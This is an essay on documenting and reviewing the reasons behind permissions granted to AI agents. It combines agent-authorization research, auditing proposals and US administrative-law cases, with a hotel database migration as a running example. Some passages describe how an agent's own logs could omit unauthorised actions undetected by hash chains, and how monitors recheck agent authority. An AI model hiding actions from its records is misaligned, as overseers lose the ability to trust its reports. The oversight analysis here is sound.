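He and Yu object to ordinary explanations because they can be persuasive and still impossible to verify. Their example is "the instance appears unused", where an instance is a rented cloud server. A reviewer who reads that sentence a month later has no way to check it. If the context is on file, the reviewer can look up how much traffic the server had when the checkers approved the shutdown. Everything that matters to the decision must therefore be in the proof or in a document it refers to, not just in an operator's memory. The limits of the login must also follow from the proof.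 The recorded context is still useful after the decision because continuous authorization, as in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), rechecks permissions as circumstances change.

In He and Yu's test with 10,000 simulated requests, the system stopped all 2,400 unsafe ones. They had designed both the unsafe requests and the rules for catching them, and they accept that the result shows the software worked as intended, not that its policies would be right elsewhere. The comparison system's result is more informative. That system checked the policy in advance but let 336 of the unsafe requests through because its information about the servers was outdated or incomplete. This is decent evidence for recording the facts behind a decision and having someone else check them.

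But none of the five parts records why anyone wants the server removed, or why switching it off overnight would not be enough. The policy basis identifies a rule without justifying it, as in Uchibeke's log. Uchibeke and Yu also acknowledge that if the context is stale or incomplete, the proof may accurately encode the wrong basis for the decision.

They could reply that their system has no standing permissions to justify. Its checks took 58 milliseconds on average, so a company could plausibly run one for every change in a long migration. But someone would still have to write the policy that lets a migration agent alter live tables, and that person would have to state the reason for allowing this.

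### Who writes the record

A record with all the right entries can still be worthless if only the people under review write it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, develops this point from common promises such as "a person approves every external email". Before anyone can check such a claim, its maker has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or are too incomplete to decide.

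In Zhao's invented example, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a person to approve a grant naming the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends anything. The agent sends a document to a press address after a user clicks to confirm in its chat window. The mail gateway, which the agent doesn't control, records the delivery, but the authorization server, which issues the grants, has no record of a grant covering it. The click doesn't count because the policy requires a grant from the server. Under the IETF draft, too, confirmation in an agent's own interface is not sufficient authorization. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim.

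Confirming the claim would be much harder, and Zhao sets three conditions for it.

There must be evidence that the record covers every action. This is usually a separate record that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team running it, does not write. Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, both with valid grants. The log would look the same if the agent had sent a third email without a grant and left it out, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether it is complete.

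**Authorization.** Independent records must show that a person approved the details that matter, such as an email's recipient, and not just "an email". According to Zhao, the newer IETF draft still doesn't require records to include such details.

Signatures and hashes can show that nobody has altered a log's entries, but not that the log records every action. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. The hash chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

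The EU AI Act's logging duty doesn't fill this gap because, as Zhao points out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duty to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists individually, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

A stated reason doesn't fit these conditions neatly, because only the grantor, the person under review, can supply it. But other people and systems can record nearly everything else about the grant. The authorization server can store the reason, the time and the exact terms before it issues the login, so the grantor can't quietly improve the wording after something goes wrong. The facts can come from a monitoring system that the grantor cannot edit. Zhao concedes that even perfect records cannot establish what the approver understood.

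### A file on the AI system itself

Whether an agent should have some access depends partly on how reliable it is, and it would be wasteful to set that out afresh in every grant. Caputo has proposed that government agencies keep this information in a "Model and System Dossier". An agency would have to compile one whenever it adopted an AI system that it would rely on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would document nine things:

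- what the system does, and whether a person reviews its output
- the data behind it
- its measured performance, including differences between groups of people
- attempts to make it fail
- how the agency will monitor it
- what anyone can reconstruct about individual decisions
- changes to the system
- who is responsible for it
- what the vendor's contract lets the agency inspect and disclose

The amount of detail would depend on the stakes. A system that recommends denying disability benefits would need extensive documentation, unlike one that sorts incoming mail.

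The dossier would become part of the administrative record, the file of evidence, alternatives and reasons on which a court reviews an agency's decision. That file is enough when officials do all the reasoning, but an AI system that does some of it may leave no reasons that people can read, so Caputo adds evidence about how well the system works. The agency would have to preserve and disclose the dossier like the rest of the record, and someone challenging a decision could object to gaps in the dossier, such as a known fault the agency never addressed.

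Like He and Yu, Caputo is suspicious of explanations. He argues that if courts only required agencies to explain what their AI systems produced, they would learn only that an agency "can tell a good story". But he does want agencies to explain choices that people make, such as deploying a system despite a weakness the agency cannot fix, or leaving something out of the dossier because of a vendor's trade secrets. Granting a permission is also a choice that people make, so Caputo's objection to explanations of AI output doesn't count against asking the grantor for a written reason.

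A dossier can't replace that reason, because it describes the system and not the permission. The coding agent's test results would be the same whether it had a read-only login or full control of the live tables. The record of a grant can cite the dossier for the agent's reliability and give the reason for the access itself.

### Fields or sentences

Most of these designs consist of structured fields, such as a date, an amount or an item from a list. With fields, software can reject a record that has no expiry date, compare the recorded scope with the login the agent got, and find every grant in the company that allows changes to live data. None of this is easy with paragraphs. But a field can hold only the answer to a question somebody thought of in advance, and explaining how a fact justifies the access usually takes a sentence.

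Fixed fields can replace written reasons, as in police searches of license-plate data. Officers searching data from Flock Safety's cameras had a box for typing a reason. In December 2025 the company added a compulsory menu of offense types and kept the typed reason as an option. Flock Safety's *Offense Type Dropdown* said the menu would make documentation more consistent and oversight simpler.

Flock was probably right about consistency, since an auditor can count menu choices. But the campaign site Have I Been Flocked noticed that the menu in Flock's screenshot included "City Planning/Traffic Analysis", which isn't an offense. A menu also does little to stop an officer from looking for a former partner, because choosing a plausible offense is as quick as typing "investigation".

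Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) reported in August that Flock would make several optional safeguards compulsory by January 1, including a tool that locks out users whose searches look abnormal. Officers will also have to enter a case code. In *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, the ACLU objects that requiring reasons has already failed to prevent abuse. It notes that police forces have recently disciplined dozens of officers for using the system for personal reasons, and that nobody knows how many others weren't caught. This is a fair objection to relying on the code alone, but a case code still has an advantage over a menu choice because it refers to something outside the form. A reviewer can look up the case and check whether the car is connected to it.

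People can fill in a field or write a prose reason without conveying anything. In a field, they can leave the default value, rate every risk "medium" or cite a policy that covers everything. In prose, they can write boilerplate such as "access required for operational purposes". A careful reader can see that boilerplate is empty but can't tell a false menu choice from a true one by looking at it. However, a fluent paragraph can hide that it contains no facts.

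The record should therefore put the terms of the grant in fields, where software can compare them with the login, and explain in a few sentences why the facts call for those terms. Each fact should have a source that a reviewer can open.

### The record for the database migration

For the hotel company's coding agent, the head of engineering might write the following.

| Entry | Text |
| --- | --- |
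| Purpose | Add a time zone to every arrival time and move all the data to the new layout. Hotel groups with properties in several time zones cannot rely on the times they see now. |
| Scope | Read, write and restructure the live tables. Spend up to $2,000 on cloud computing. Start one helper agent with read-only access. An engineer must approve the deletion of any table. |
| Reasons for this scope | About 900 bookings and changes arrive every hour, day and night. Converting a copy would take 11 hours, so the copy would be missing about 9,900 of them when we switched to it. Computing should cost about $1,550, and the rest is a margin for repeated runs. The helper writes tests and has no need to change data. Restoring a deleted table takes six hours, during which hotels could not check guests in. |
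| Alternatives rejected | Keeping a converted copy in step with the live tables: we have no tool for this, and building one would take three weeks. Having an engineer run each change: there will be tens of thousands, too many to read. Closing bookings for a night: our contracts with the hotels do not allow it. |
| Evidence relied on | Booking rate: monitoring system, last 90 days. Time and cost: trial conversion of a copy of the 420,000 reservations with the earliest arrival dates, a fifth of the total, which took 2.2 hours, cost $310 and produced no errors. Restoration time: last backup drill. Reliability of the agent: the company's test file on it. |
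| Expiry | End of day 14, or completion of the work if that comes sooner. The plan allows four working days to finish the conversion program and test it on a copy, two to convert the live tables and four to check the results. |
| Grantor | Tom Bakker, head of engineering. The login system stored this record at 08:40 on day 1, before it issued the login. |

Software can check that the scope and expiry match the login and that a named person made the grant before the agent started. The remaining entries are for human readers and contain a separate reason for each limit, because a good reason for working on the live tables doesn't justify a $2,000 budget or a fourteen-day login.

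The evidence entry specifies which reservations were in the trial, because "we tested it" would give the security team no details to question. The booking rate comes from a monitoring system that the head of engineering cannot edit. Even if the coding agent gathered the other figures, the record names Bakker as responsible for judging that the company could not spare three weeks for a safer method.

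Bakker might also have had a motive that is not in the table, such as having promised a large customer the new layout by the end of the month. Adding more entries would not reliably reveal such a motive.

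## When the reasons must be given, and when they expire

The hotel company's login system stored Tom Bakker's reasons at 08:40 on the first day, before it issued the login. Bakker would have found it easier to get them right in the second week, when he knew what had gone wrong and what the security team was asking. American courts have dealt with the temptation to improve reasons afterwards since 1943. They judge an agency's decision on the reasons it had at the time and disregard better ones that its lawyers think of later.

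That rule helps a reviewer decide whether a permission was justified when someone granted it, but not whether it is still justified later. If a permission lasts two weeks, a reason that was good on the first day may no longer hold on the tenth.

### The SEC loses, then wins with the same result

The rule comes from a dispute over shares. In 1937 the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve a reorganization, and its managers submitted four plans in less than three years. While the SEC was considering them, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's preferred shares on the open market. The fourth plan would have converted those shares into more than 10% of the new company's common stock, with a book value about three and a half times what they had paid.

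The SEC accepted that the managers had been honest, disclosed everything and paid a fair price. It still wouldn't approve the plan until the company changed it to make the managers give up their shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other preferred shareholders received the new stock. The SEC said it was simply applying principles that courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court rejected this explanation because courts had never barred directors from trading in their company's shares merely because they were directors. The SEC's lawyers also argued that managers control the timing of a reorganization, and that the SEC knew from long experience how dangerous it was to let them trade during one. The Court agreed that the SEC could have acted on such grounds, but sent the case back because the SEC had not done so.

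An appeal court normally upholds a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, since sending the case back would waste time. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote the majority opinion, explained why this rule doesn't apply to agencies. Congress had given the SEC, not the courts, the job of deciding what was fair to investors. Judges who supplied a policy judgment that the SEC had never made would be doing the SEC's job, much as an appeal court would be doing the jury's job if it found a missing fact itself. Frankfurter added that courts can't review a decision unless they know what it was based on.

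Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by two colleagues. He thought the SEC's reasons were clear enough and pointed out that it could now reach the same result by using more words.

The company asked the SEC to let the managers have the same stock as everyone else, and in 1945 the SEC again refused. This time it explained that managers influence the share price through the accounts and dividends, that only they can file or amend a plan, and that they get early hints of what the SEC will accept. Managers who are buying shares therefore have a motive and the means to keep the price low. Because the SEC thought it practically impossible to establish afterwards that they hadn't done so, it didn't require proof of wrongdoing. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the order in an opinion by Justice Frank Murphy, one of the 1943 dissenters. He acknowledged that the SEC had "recast its rationale, and reached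 the same result".

Justice Robert Jackson dissented, and Frankfurter joined him. The order and the evidence were the same and Congress hadn't changed the law, so Jackson thought the Court had made review "a hopeless formality". He also mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's accumulated experience with a problem that the majority itself said the agency had never faced.

Jackson was right that the managers gained very little from winning the first time. But the SEC's first decision had relied on a legal rule that didn't exist, so to win it had to commit itself publicly to a view of how managers can abuse a reorganization. Other companies could read that view, and a court could compare it with the facts. The SEC was also free to change its mind once it learned that the law didn't require the result. If the court had supplied the better argument itself in 1943, the SEC would have lost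 that choice.

A general rule adopted in advance might have avoided most of this. In a letter to the Chief Justice nine days before the first ruling, Frankfurter (1943) agreed that such a rule would have created "a totally different situation", but he wanted the opinion only to hint at this, so that the SEC would not take it as a suggestion. A company that often lets agents work on live data could likewise write a policy that gives reasons for allowing it in such cases, and each grant could cite that policy.

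### Explanations written for a lawsuit

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court reviewed a decision that came with no reasons. The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a six-lane highway through a 342-acre park in Memphis. The road would destroy 26 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park. Federal law allowed this only if no other route was "feasible and prudent" and the plan did everything possible to limit the harm. The Secretary didn't explain why the other routes wouldn't work when he announced his approval.

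When opponents sued, the government submitted sworn statements, written for the lawsuit, that the Secretary had made the decision himself and that the facts supported it. Two lower courts accepted them. The Supreme Court called them post hoc rationalizations and told the trial court to look instead at the full record the Secretary had when he decided. If the judge couldn't tell from that record why he had decided as he did, the judge could question the officials involved, although courts usually avoid this. The Secretary could also write formal findings, but the judge would have to read them critically because they too would come after the decision.

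When the reason existed matters more than when somebody wrote it down. Shapiro and Murphy (2016), in *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*, point out that *Chenery* doesn't strictly require an agency to explain itself at the time, and that courts occasionally let officials fill gaps later. Those additions may explain the original record but may not add new justifications. The hotel company could use the same distinction. An email that Bakker sent on the first day is decent evidence of what he was thinking then, even if nobody copied it into the record. But a company has no judge who can question Bakker under oath, so collecting the reason before issuing the login is much easier than reconstructing it afterwards.

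The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) shows how far an official can go in improving an explanation. The case was about Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a program for people without legal status who had come to the United States as children. It let about 700,000 of them stay and work for renewable two-year periods. In September 2017 the acting head of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, ended the program after the Attorney General advised her that it was unlawful. Several groups sued, and one trial court gave the department 90 days to explain its legal conclusion more fully. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded with a memorandum that left Duke's decision in place and added several new justifications.

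The Court held that Nielsen could either expand on the reasons Duke had given or make a new decision and defend it with reasons of her own. Because she chose not to make a new decision, she was limited to Duke's reasons. Most of her memorandum had little to do with them, so the Court disregarded it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed and, according to Oyez's summary of *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, thought the memorandum explained the decision reasonably and should have been enough.

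Kavanaugh's view has some appeal, since the department clearly still wanted to end the program and a new decision would have looked much like the old one. But the difference between expanding a reason and replacing it is useful for AI permissions, especially in emergencies. Suppose an engineer gives an agent write access at three in the morning with the one-line reason "payment queue blocked, agent needs to remove the corrupt entries". The next day the engineer can expand on that reason by explaining how the entries got there and why read access would not have been enough. If the engineer adds that the agent was also useful for testing a new backup system, that is a new reason and needs a new grant.

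### Why later reasons don't count

The Court in *Regents* gave three grounds for the rule. The rule makes agencies accountable to the public, gives people confidence that the reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit, and keeps review orderly because the reasons under review don't change. In *Chenery*, the Court had given another ground, that the decision should stay with the body Congress chose to make it.

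A more practical argument for requiring reasons up front comes from a 1977 appeals court decision, *Tabor v. Joint Board for Enrollment of Actuaries*, which Shapiro and Murphy discuss. The board had issued a rule on who could qualify as an actuary without publishing an explanation, then attached a statement of reasons to a court filing. The judges refused to consider the statement. They thought that if agencies could give their reasons later, they would have no practical incentive to explain rules when they issued them.

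This is probably the strongest ground for AI permissions. Issuing a login takes seconds and explaining it takes longer, so a grantor who can safely wait to explain until someone asks will usually wait, and most of the time nobody will ask. The concern about courts taking over an agency's job matters less here, because a company can let its security team make these decisions if it wants to. But if the security team thinks of a good justification for Bakker, it will never find out whether he had one.

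### The case for accepting them

Courts once demanded far less of agencies. In *Pacific States Box & Basket Co. v. White* (1935), a case about the size of berry containers, the Supreme Court asked only whether "any state of facts reasonably can be conceived" that would support the rule. To pass this test, an agency needed little more than a lawyer who could think of a plausible justification. Judges were still applying it to regulations in the 1960s. In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency issued its first national air quality standards three months after proposing them, with a one-page explanation.

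During the 1970s courts extended the *Chenery* rule to regulations, and the Supreme Court confirmed this in *State Farm* in 1983. Shapiro and Murphy think this was a mistake. A court may cancel a regulation because the agency failed to answer a comment that the judges, perhaps years later, consider significant. The agency can't supply the missing answer in court, so it tries to answer everything in advance. Its opponents, often wealthy companies, then have a reason to send more comments, since the agency might miss one. Shapiro and Murphy cite an estimate that the explanation of a complex rule runs 200 to 1,000 pages and responds to 10,000 to a million pages of comments. No one person reads it all, and a sensible rule can still fail because of a gap the agency could easily have filled.

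Their remedy, which Judge Patricia Wald had suggested in 1997, is to let agencies offer new reasons in court only if the information behind those reasons was open to outside scrutiny while the agency was making the rule. An agency could draw a new argument from a study it had published with its proposal, but not from one it found after someone sued. An opponent who found a gap in the agency's reasons would usually get an explanation rather than have the rule cancelled, and so would have less reason to look for gaps. Shapiro and Murphy argue that courts already do something similar when they leave a badly explained rule in force while the agency repairs the explanation.

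One objection is that the new reasons would be insincere. Shapiro and Murphy reply that sincerity means little when staff and contractors write hundreds of pages that the agency head never reads in full. Agencies also make most of their real choices before they publish a proposal, so even a timely explanation is largely a justification of decisions already made. Another objection is that agencies would hold back their best arguments to surprise challengers in court. Shapiro and Murphy think this would rarely work against well-informed opponents, and that a judge could always allow another round of written argument.

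This argument is persuasive for large regulations but much weaker for individual permissions. Shapiro and Murphy accept that the *Chenery* rule makes sense for relatively simple decisions about particular people. Nobody wants immigration judges to roll dice, they write, even if the dice sometimes land on an answer that someone can justify later. Giving one agent one login is a similarly simple decision, because one person makes it and can set out the reasons in half a page, and no opponent will submit a million pages of comments. A company-wide policy on what all coding agents may do is more like a regulation, because it depends on many people and many predictions. For such a policy, the company could reasonably let its managers add arguments later, if those arguments rely on evidence that reviewers could already see.

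The 1935 test would be a poor choice for either because practically every grant would pass it. A capable engineer can imagine facts that would justify almost any access.

### An explanation after an outage

Suppose that on the eighth day, while the coding agent is converting the live tables, one of its commands locks the main reservations table for 50 minutes in the late afternoon. Hotels can't check anyone in. The security team asks why the agent was allowed to restructure tables at the busiest time of day, and finds that Bakker's record doesn't mention the time of day. The next morning Bakker writes that daytime work was safer, because the nightly backup runs from one to five and a conversion during those hours could have spoiled it.

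The explanation may well be true, and it would easily pass the 1935 test. It might also meet Shapiro and Murphy's condition. Bakker's record cited the last backup drill as evidence, so the security team could have read the backup hours on the first day if the report on that drill gives them. But the explanation would fail under *Chenery* and *Regents*, because Bakker hadn't considered the backup hours when he made the grant.

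The stricter answer is better here. If Bakker can produce a first-day message in which he discussed the backup hours, the security team should accept that he had the reason at the time. Otherwise, it should conclude that nobody thought about when the agent would work. That is the most useful thing the company could learn from the outage, and a record that Bakker could revise afterwards would hide it.

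He can still add detail to what he wrote. He recorded that bookings arrive day and night, and he could support that with hourly figures from the monitoring system without changing the reason. He can also take the backup hours into account from now on by making a new grant on the ninth day that bars the agent from restructuring tables both during the backup and in the late afternoon. That grant would have its own date and cover only what the agent does afterwards.

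The rule should also protect Bakker. The outage shows that something went wrong, but the security team should judge his decision by what he knew or could have found out on the first day.

### When the grantor changes position

Bakker might also want to change the terms when nothing has gone wrong, for instance by asking for a third week. American law has a rule for agencies that change a policy. The Federal Communications Commission had for years tolerated an isolated swear word in a live broadcast, and then began to treat it as indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the change by five votes to four in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). Under the ruling, an agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy, and the statute must permit the new one. The agency must also have good reasons for the new policy and believe it to be better than the old one, but it doesn't have to prove that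 it is better.

The agency has to explain more when the new policy rests on facts that contradict those behind the old one, or when people have come to rely on the old policy. Duke's decision to end DACA failed partly because she hadn't considered whether the program's 700,000 participants had relied on it. The Supreme Court required her to weigh their interests against the department's other concerns, but not to give them any particular accommodation.

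*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) shows how hard it can be to prove that an agency has changed its position. The Food and Drug Administration had refused to let companies sell flavored liquids for e-cigarettes. The companies complained that the agency had changed its requirements between advising them on their applications and deciding on them. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of this complaint. The agency's guidance had largely avoided committing it to a particular kind of scientific evidence, so the refusals were consistent enough with that guidance. The Court left a narrower question, about the agency's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans, to the lower court.

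A vague reason is easy to abandon without anyone noticing. If Bakker had written only "needed for the migration", he could ask for a third week, a larger budget or fewer approvals without contradicting himself. His actual record gives reviewers something to compare with later requests. It allows four working days for checking the results, so if he asks for another week, he should explain why four days weren't enough. He also wrote that restoring a table takes six hours, so if he wants the agent to delete tables without an engineer's approval, he should have to address that, perhaps by pointing to a faster backup system.

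### When the facts change and nobody decides anything

The duty in *Fox* applies only when somebody changes a policy. A standing permission can lose its justification while the grantor does nothing. This is more likely with AI agents because the agent itself can change. A vendor can replace an agent's underlying model without altering its name, login or tools.

Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger" for government agencies. An agency might use an AI system to apply a regulation to thousands of claims. If an update leads the system to approve different people, the regulation has changed in practice even though its text hasn't. Caputo would treat such an update as an amendment, so the agency would have to complete a new procedure before relying on it. His dossier on each AI system would record its versions, which would help outsiders see when such an update had occurred.

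The word "material" is important because vendors update their systems often, and repeating the full procedure each time would be unworkable. Deciding which updates are material is hard, because a small update can change how a model handles a rare case that nobody tested, while a large one may make no difference to the task at hand. A company can at least rerun the tests it relied on when it granted the permission and see whether the results have changed.

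*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, the proposal for rechecking permissions as circumstances change, covers more than the model. Its central idea is that evidence can be perfectly valid and still be about the wrong situation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* counts a piece of evidence *e* at time *t* only when two things are true:

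Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

Here *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test report is valid if it is authentic and hasn't expired. It is applicable only if the agent and its conditions still resemble those in the test.

The software records what each permission depends on. When something changes, it identifies the evidence affected and the claims that evidence supported, then determines whether to reduce the agent's authority. For example, a trading agent may have passed its tests in calm markets. If the market suddenly becomes turbulent, those tests no longer apply, and the software can lower the agent's trading limits, require a person's approval or allow the agent only to make recommendations. It can restore the authority when suitable evidence is available again, but never beyond a maximum set by a person.

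An agent's authority can also shrink after the software approves an action but before the agent carries it out. The proposal therefore numbers each state of the agent's authority. Suppose the software approves an order under number 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, the market changes, the agent's limit falls and the number becomes 42. The last checkpoint then rejects the order, which needs a new approval under the new limit. Nobody has edited a policy or withdrawn a login, so a system that checked only for those events would have let the order through.

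The evidence for this is thin so far. The tests covered a single trading setup with a simulated broker, and the paper does not claim to show that the method prevents harm in other fields. A deeper limitation is that the software can follow only the dependencies it has been given. If nobody has recorded that a permission assumes calm markets, the software won't respond when markets become turbulent.

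Stated reasons could help show which facts somebody should monitor, because a good one already lists the facts that justify a permission and the source of each. An expiry date is still useful as a backstop, because it forces people to re-examine assumptions that nobody thought to write down.

Rechecking a permission must not overwrite the old reasons for it, though. If the software replaces them every time the facts change, the record will look up to date, but nobody will be able to tell what justified an action the agent took last week. *Regents* suggests the right approach, which is to treat each change as a new decision with its own reasons and keep the earlier reasons unchanged.

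### A new model in the second week

On the tenth day, the vendor replaces the model behind the hotel company's coding agent. The login still works and every term of the grant is the same, but the facts that Bakker relied on have changed.

| Fact in Bakker's record | With the new model |
| --- | --- |
| About 900 bookings and changes arrive every hour | Still holds |
| Restoring a deleted table takes six hours | Still holds |
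| Contracts with the hotels rule out closing bookings for a night | Still holds |
| The trial conversion produced no errors | True, but the old model ran it |
| The company's test file shows that the agent is reliable | True of the old model only |

The two facts about the agent's reliability no longer support the grant, so the agent shouldn't keep its write access just because the login hasn't expired. The login system could restrict the agent to read-only access as soon as the model changes. For that to work, the company has to record the model's version with the grant and check it whenever the agent connects, because the vendor may not announce the change.

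The company can then run its reliability tests on the new model and repeat the trial conversion on the same test copy. The first trial took 2.2 hours and cost $310, so a repeat at the same price would fit within the $450 that Bakker left in the budget for repeated runs. If the results are as good as before, he can restore the access in a new entry that cites them.

He may find that he no longer has a reason to. The agent needed to change the live tables because a converted copy would have been out of date before the switch. According to Bakker's plan, the conversion should have finished on the eighth day, and the agent has only been checking the results since. Checking requires reading the tables, and an engineer could approve the occasional correction. The main reason for write access ended two days before the new model arrived and six days before the login was due to expire.

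## How reviewers test the reasons

The hotel company's security team must read Tom Bakker's reasons and decide whether they are good enough, although its members know much less than he does about the reservations database. Judges have the same problem when they review a technical regulation. The best-known statement of their method, hard-look review, is in a 1983 case about seatbelts. Lawyers still disagree about how closely courts examine an agency's reasons.

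### Seatbelts, airbags and a missing alternative

The US Department of Transportation first required seatbelts in all new cars in 1967, but too few people wore them. It then turned to "passive restraints", which protect people in a crash without any effort from them. One was the airbag, and another was the automatic seatbelt, which hangs from the door and moves into place by itself. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the department, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. The department ordered carmakers to install them in stages from the 1982 model year and let each company choose between airbags and automatic belts.

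NHTSA had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. By 1981 the carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99%, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. Someone who had detached a belt would have to make an effort to use it again, which was the problem with ordinary belts. NHTSA decided that it could no longer predict much of an increase in belt use. The rule would cost about $1 billion, and the agency feared that an expensive failure would turn the public against safety rules, so it rescinded the requirement. The government had issued about 60 notices imposing, changing, dropping and restoring the rule, according to the Supreme Court's ruling (text on FindLaw).

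Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) all nine justices found the repeal arbitrary because NHTSA had never considered requiring airbags. If detachable belts didn't work, that justified no longer accepting them, but it didn't justify giving up on airbags, which the agency still believed could save lives. The repeal's defenders told the Court that airbags might be hard to fit in small cars and that the public might dislike them. The justices disregarded both points because, as in *Chenery*, the agency itself hadn't relied on them.

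The Court didn't require agencies to consider every alternative anyone can think of, but airbags were an obvious one for NHTSA because they were one of the two devices its own rule allowed.

The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that, unlike an ordinary belt, an automatic belt keeps working once reattached until someone detaches it again, so inertia favors its use. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, and NHTSA hadn't explained why these people wouldn't wear automatic belts more often. The majority accepted that an agency may drop a rule because its benefits are seriously uncertain, but held that the agency must discuss the evidence it has and can't just recite "substantial uncertainty".

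Justice William Rehnquist, joined by three colleagues, thought NHTSA had explained this part well enough. Some of the best evidence for automatic belts came from the Volkswagen Rabbit, where belt use was 34% with manual belts and 84% with automatic ones. But the buyers had chosen the automatic belts, and the car wouldn't start until the belt was connected. Rehnquist found it reasonable for NHTSA to conclude that the figures were little help in predicting belt use among drivers who hadn't asked for automatic belts and could easily detach them.

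He also suspected that the agency had changed its mind because the country had elected a president from the other party, and he saw nothing wrong with that. A new administration may worry more about cost or public resistance than the last one, as long as it stays within the law. But he didn't think the election excused the agency from explaining itself, and he agreed with the majority about the airbags. The same seems right for a company. A new head of engineering can accept more risk than the previous one, but still has to explain why a particular agent needs a particular login.

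### Four ways an explanation can fail

Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The legal scholar Richard Pierce, in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, quotes the Court's list of what would normally make a rule arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
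- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
- Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

As Pierce reads the case, NHTSA overlooked an alternative and relied on a finding that didn't fit the evidence. A court can find either fault without deciding whether cars should have had airbags.

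The Court used the same approach in *Regents*, the DACA case. As *Responding to Alternatives* explains, the government's reasons for ending the program concerned only the benefits it gave participants, but the government also ended their protection from deportation. As in the airbag case, the reasons supported a smaller change than the one the government made.

### How hard the courts look

Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, argue that lawyers greatly overstate the importance of *State Farm*. They counted 64 cases since the Supreme Court's 1982 term in which the Court ruled on whether an agency had acted arbitrarily. Agencies lost only five of these cases on that ground alone, a success rate of 92%. They lost three more both for acting arbitrarily and for misreading a statute, and counting those lowers the rate to about 88%.

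They think a case from the same term, *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), is a better guide. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew up a table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel for licensing power plants. The table had no figure for the long-term effects of storing the most dangerous waste because, as the Supreme Court explained, the commission's staff believed that somebody would develop the technology to isolate it. An appeals court found this "zero-release" assumption arbitrary, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that judges should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science".

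According to Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, the Court took into account that the commission had disclosed the scientific doubts about waste storage, the weak point in its reasoning, and had estimated the environmental risks cautiously. So even this very deferential ruling gives some support to asking for a frank explanation.

Gersen and Vermeule's deeper argument is that the facts often don't favor one choice over another. The Secretary of the Interior once had to decide whether a lizard was a threatened species when nobody had reliable figures on how many there were. Either decision would have looked arbitrary to a judge who wanted a decisive reason for it. The Secretary still had a good reason to decide, because the law required a decision. Agencies also have good reasons to stop looking for the best policy once they have found an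 acceptable one, since searching takes time and money. If courts demand more than this, Gersen and Vermeule expect agencies to make up reasons. They think courts should strike down a decision only if the agency can't justify it even by pointing to the limits on its time and knowledge.

*Judulang v. Holder* (2011) was one of the rare cases that an agency lost. Immigration authorities had decided which residents could apply for relief from deportation by comparing statutory provisions in a way that had nothing to do with whether someone should be deported. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that agencies must always give a reasoned explanation, though this is "not a high bar".

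But the count of cases doesn't show how strict the courts are. If judges were very demanding, agencies would prepare their decisions more carefully and might win just as often. The government's lawyers also choose which defeats to take to the Supreme Court and may pick the strongest cases. Gersen and Vermeule raise both problems. Their best reply is David Zaring's review of many studies, which found that agencies win about 70% of the time whatever standard the court applies. But win rates would also be roughly the same if agencies adjusted their care to the standard, so the review doesn't settle the matter. Similarly, a security team that approves 95% of requests may be lax, or the managers who submit the requests may have learned what it expects.

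The Supreme Court's later cases don't follow a clear trend. The Court was fairly strict in *Regents*, but a year later, in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), it unanimously upheld an FCC order finding three of the agency's media ownership rules no longer necessary. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that courts simply ensure that an agency has acted within a "zone of reasonableness", according to the Federalist Society's *Arbitrary and Capricious Review at the Court After FCC v. Prometheus*.

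The Court was much stricter in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency had issued a plan to stop pollution in some states from blowing into others. Opponents had asked, rather indirectly, whether the plan's limits would still make sense if some states dropped out. The Court put the plan on hold because the agency hadn't adequately answered. William Buzbee, in The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Rule of Law and Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026), says the outcome depended on a single, arguably elliptical comment. In 2025 the Court stressed deference again in *Seven County*, a case about environmental reviews.

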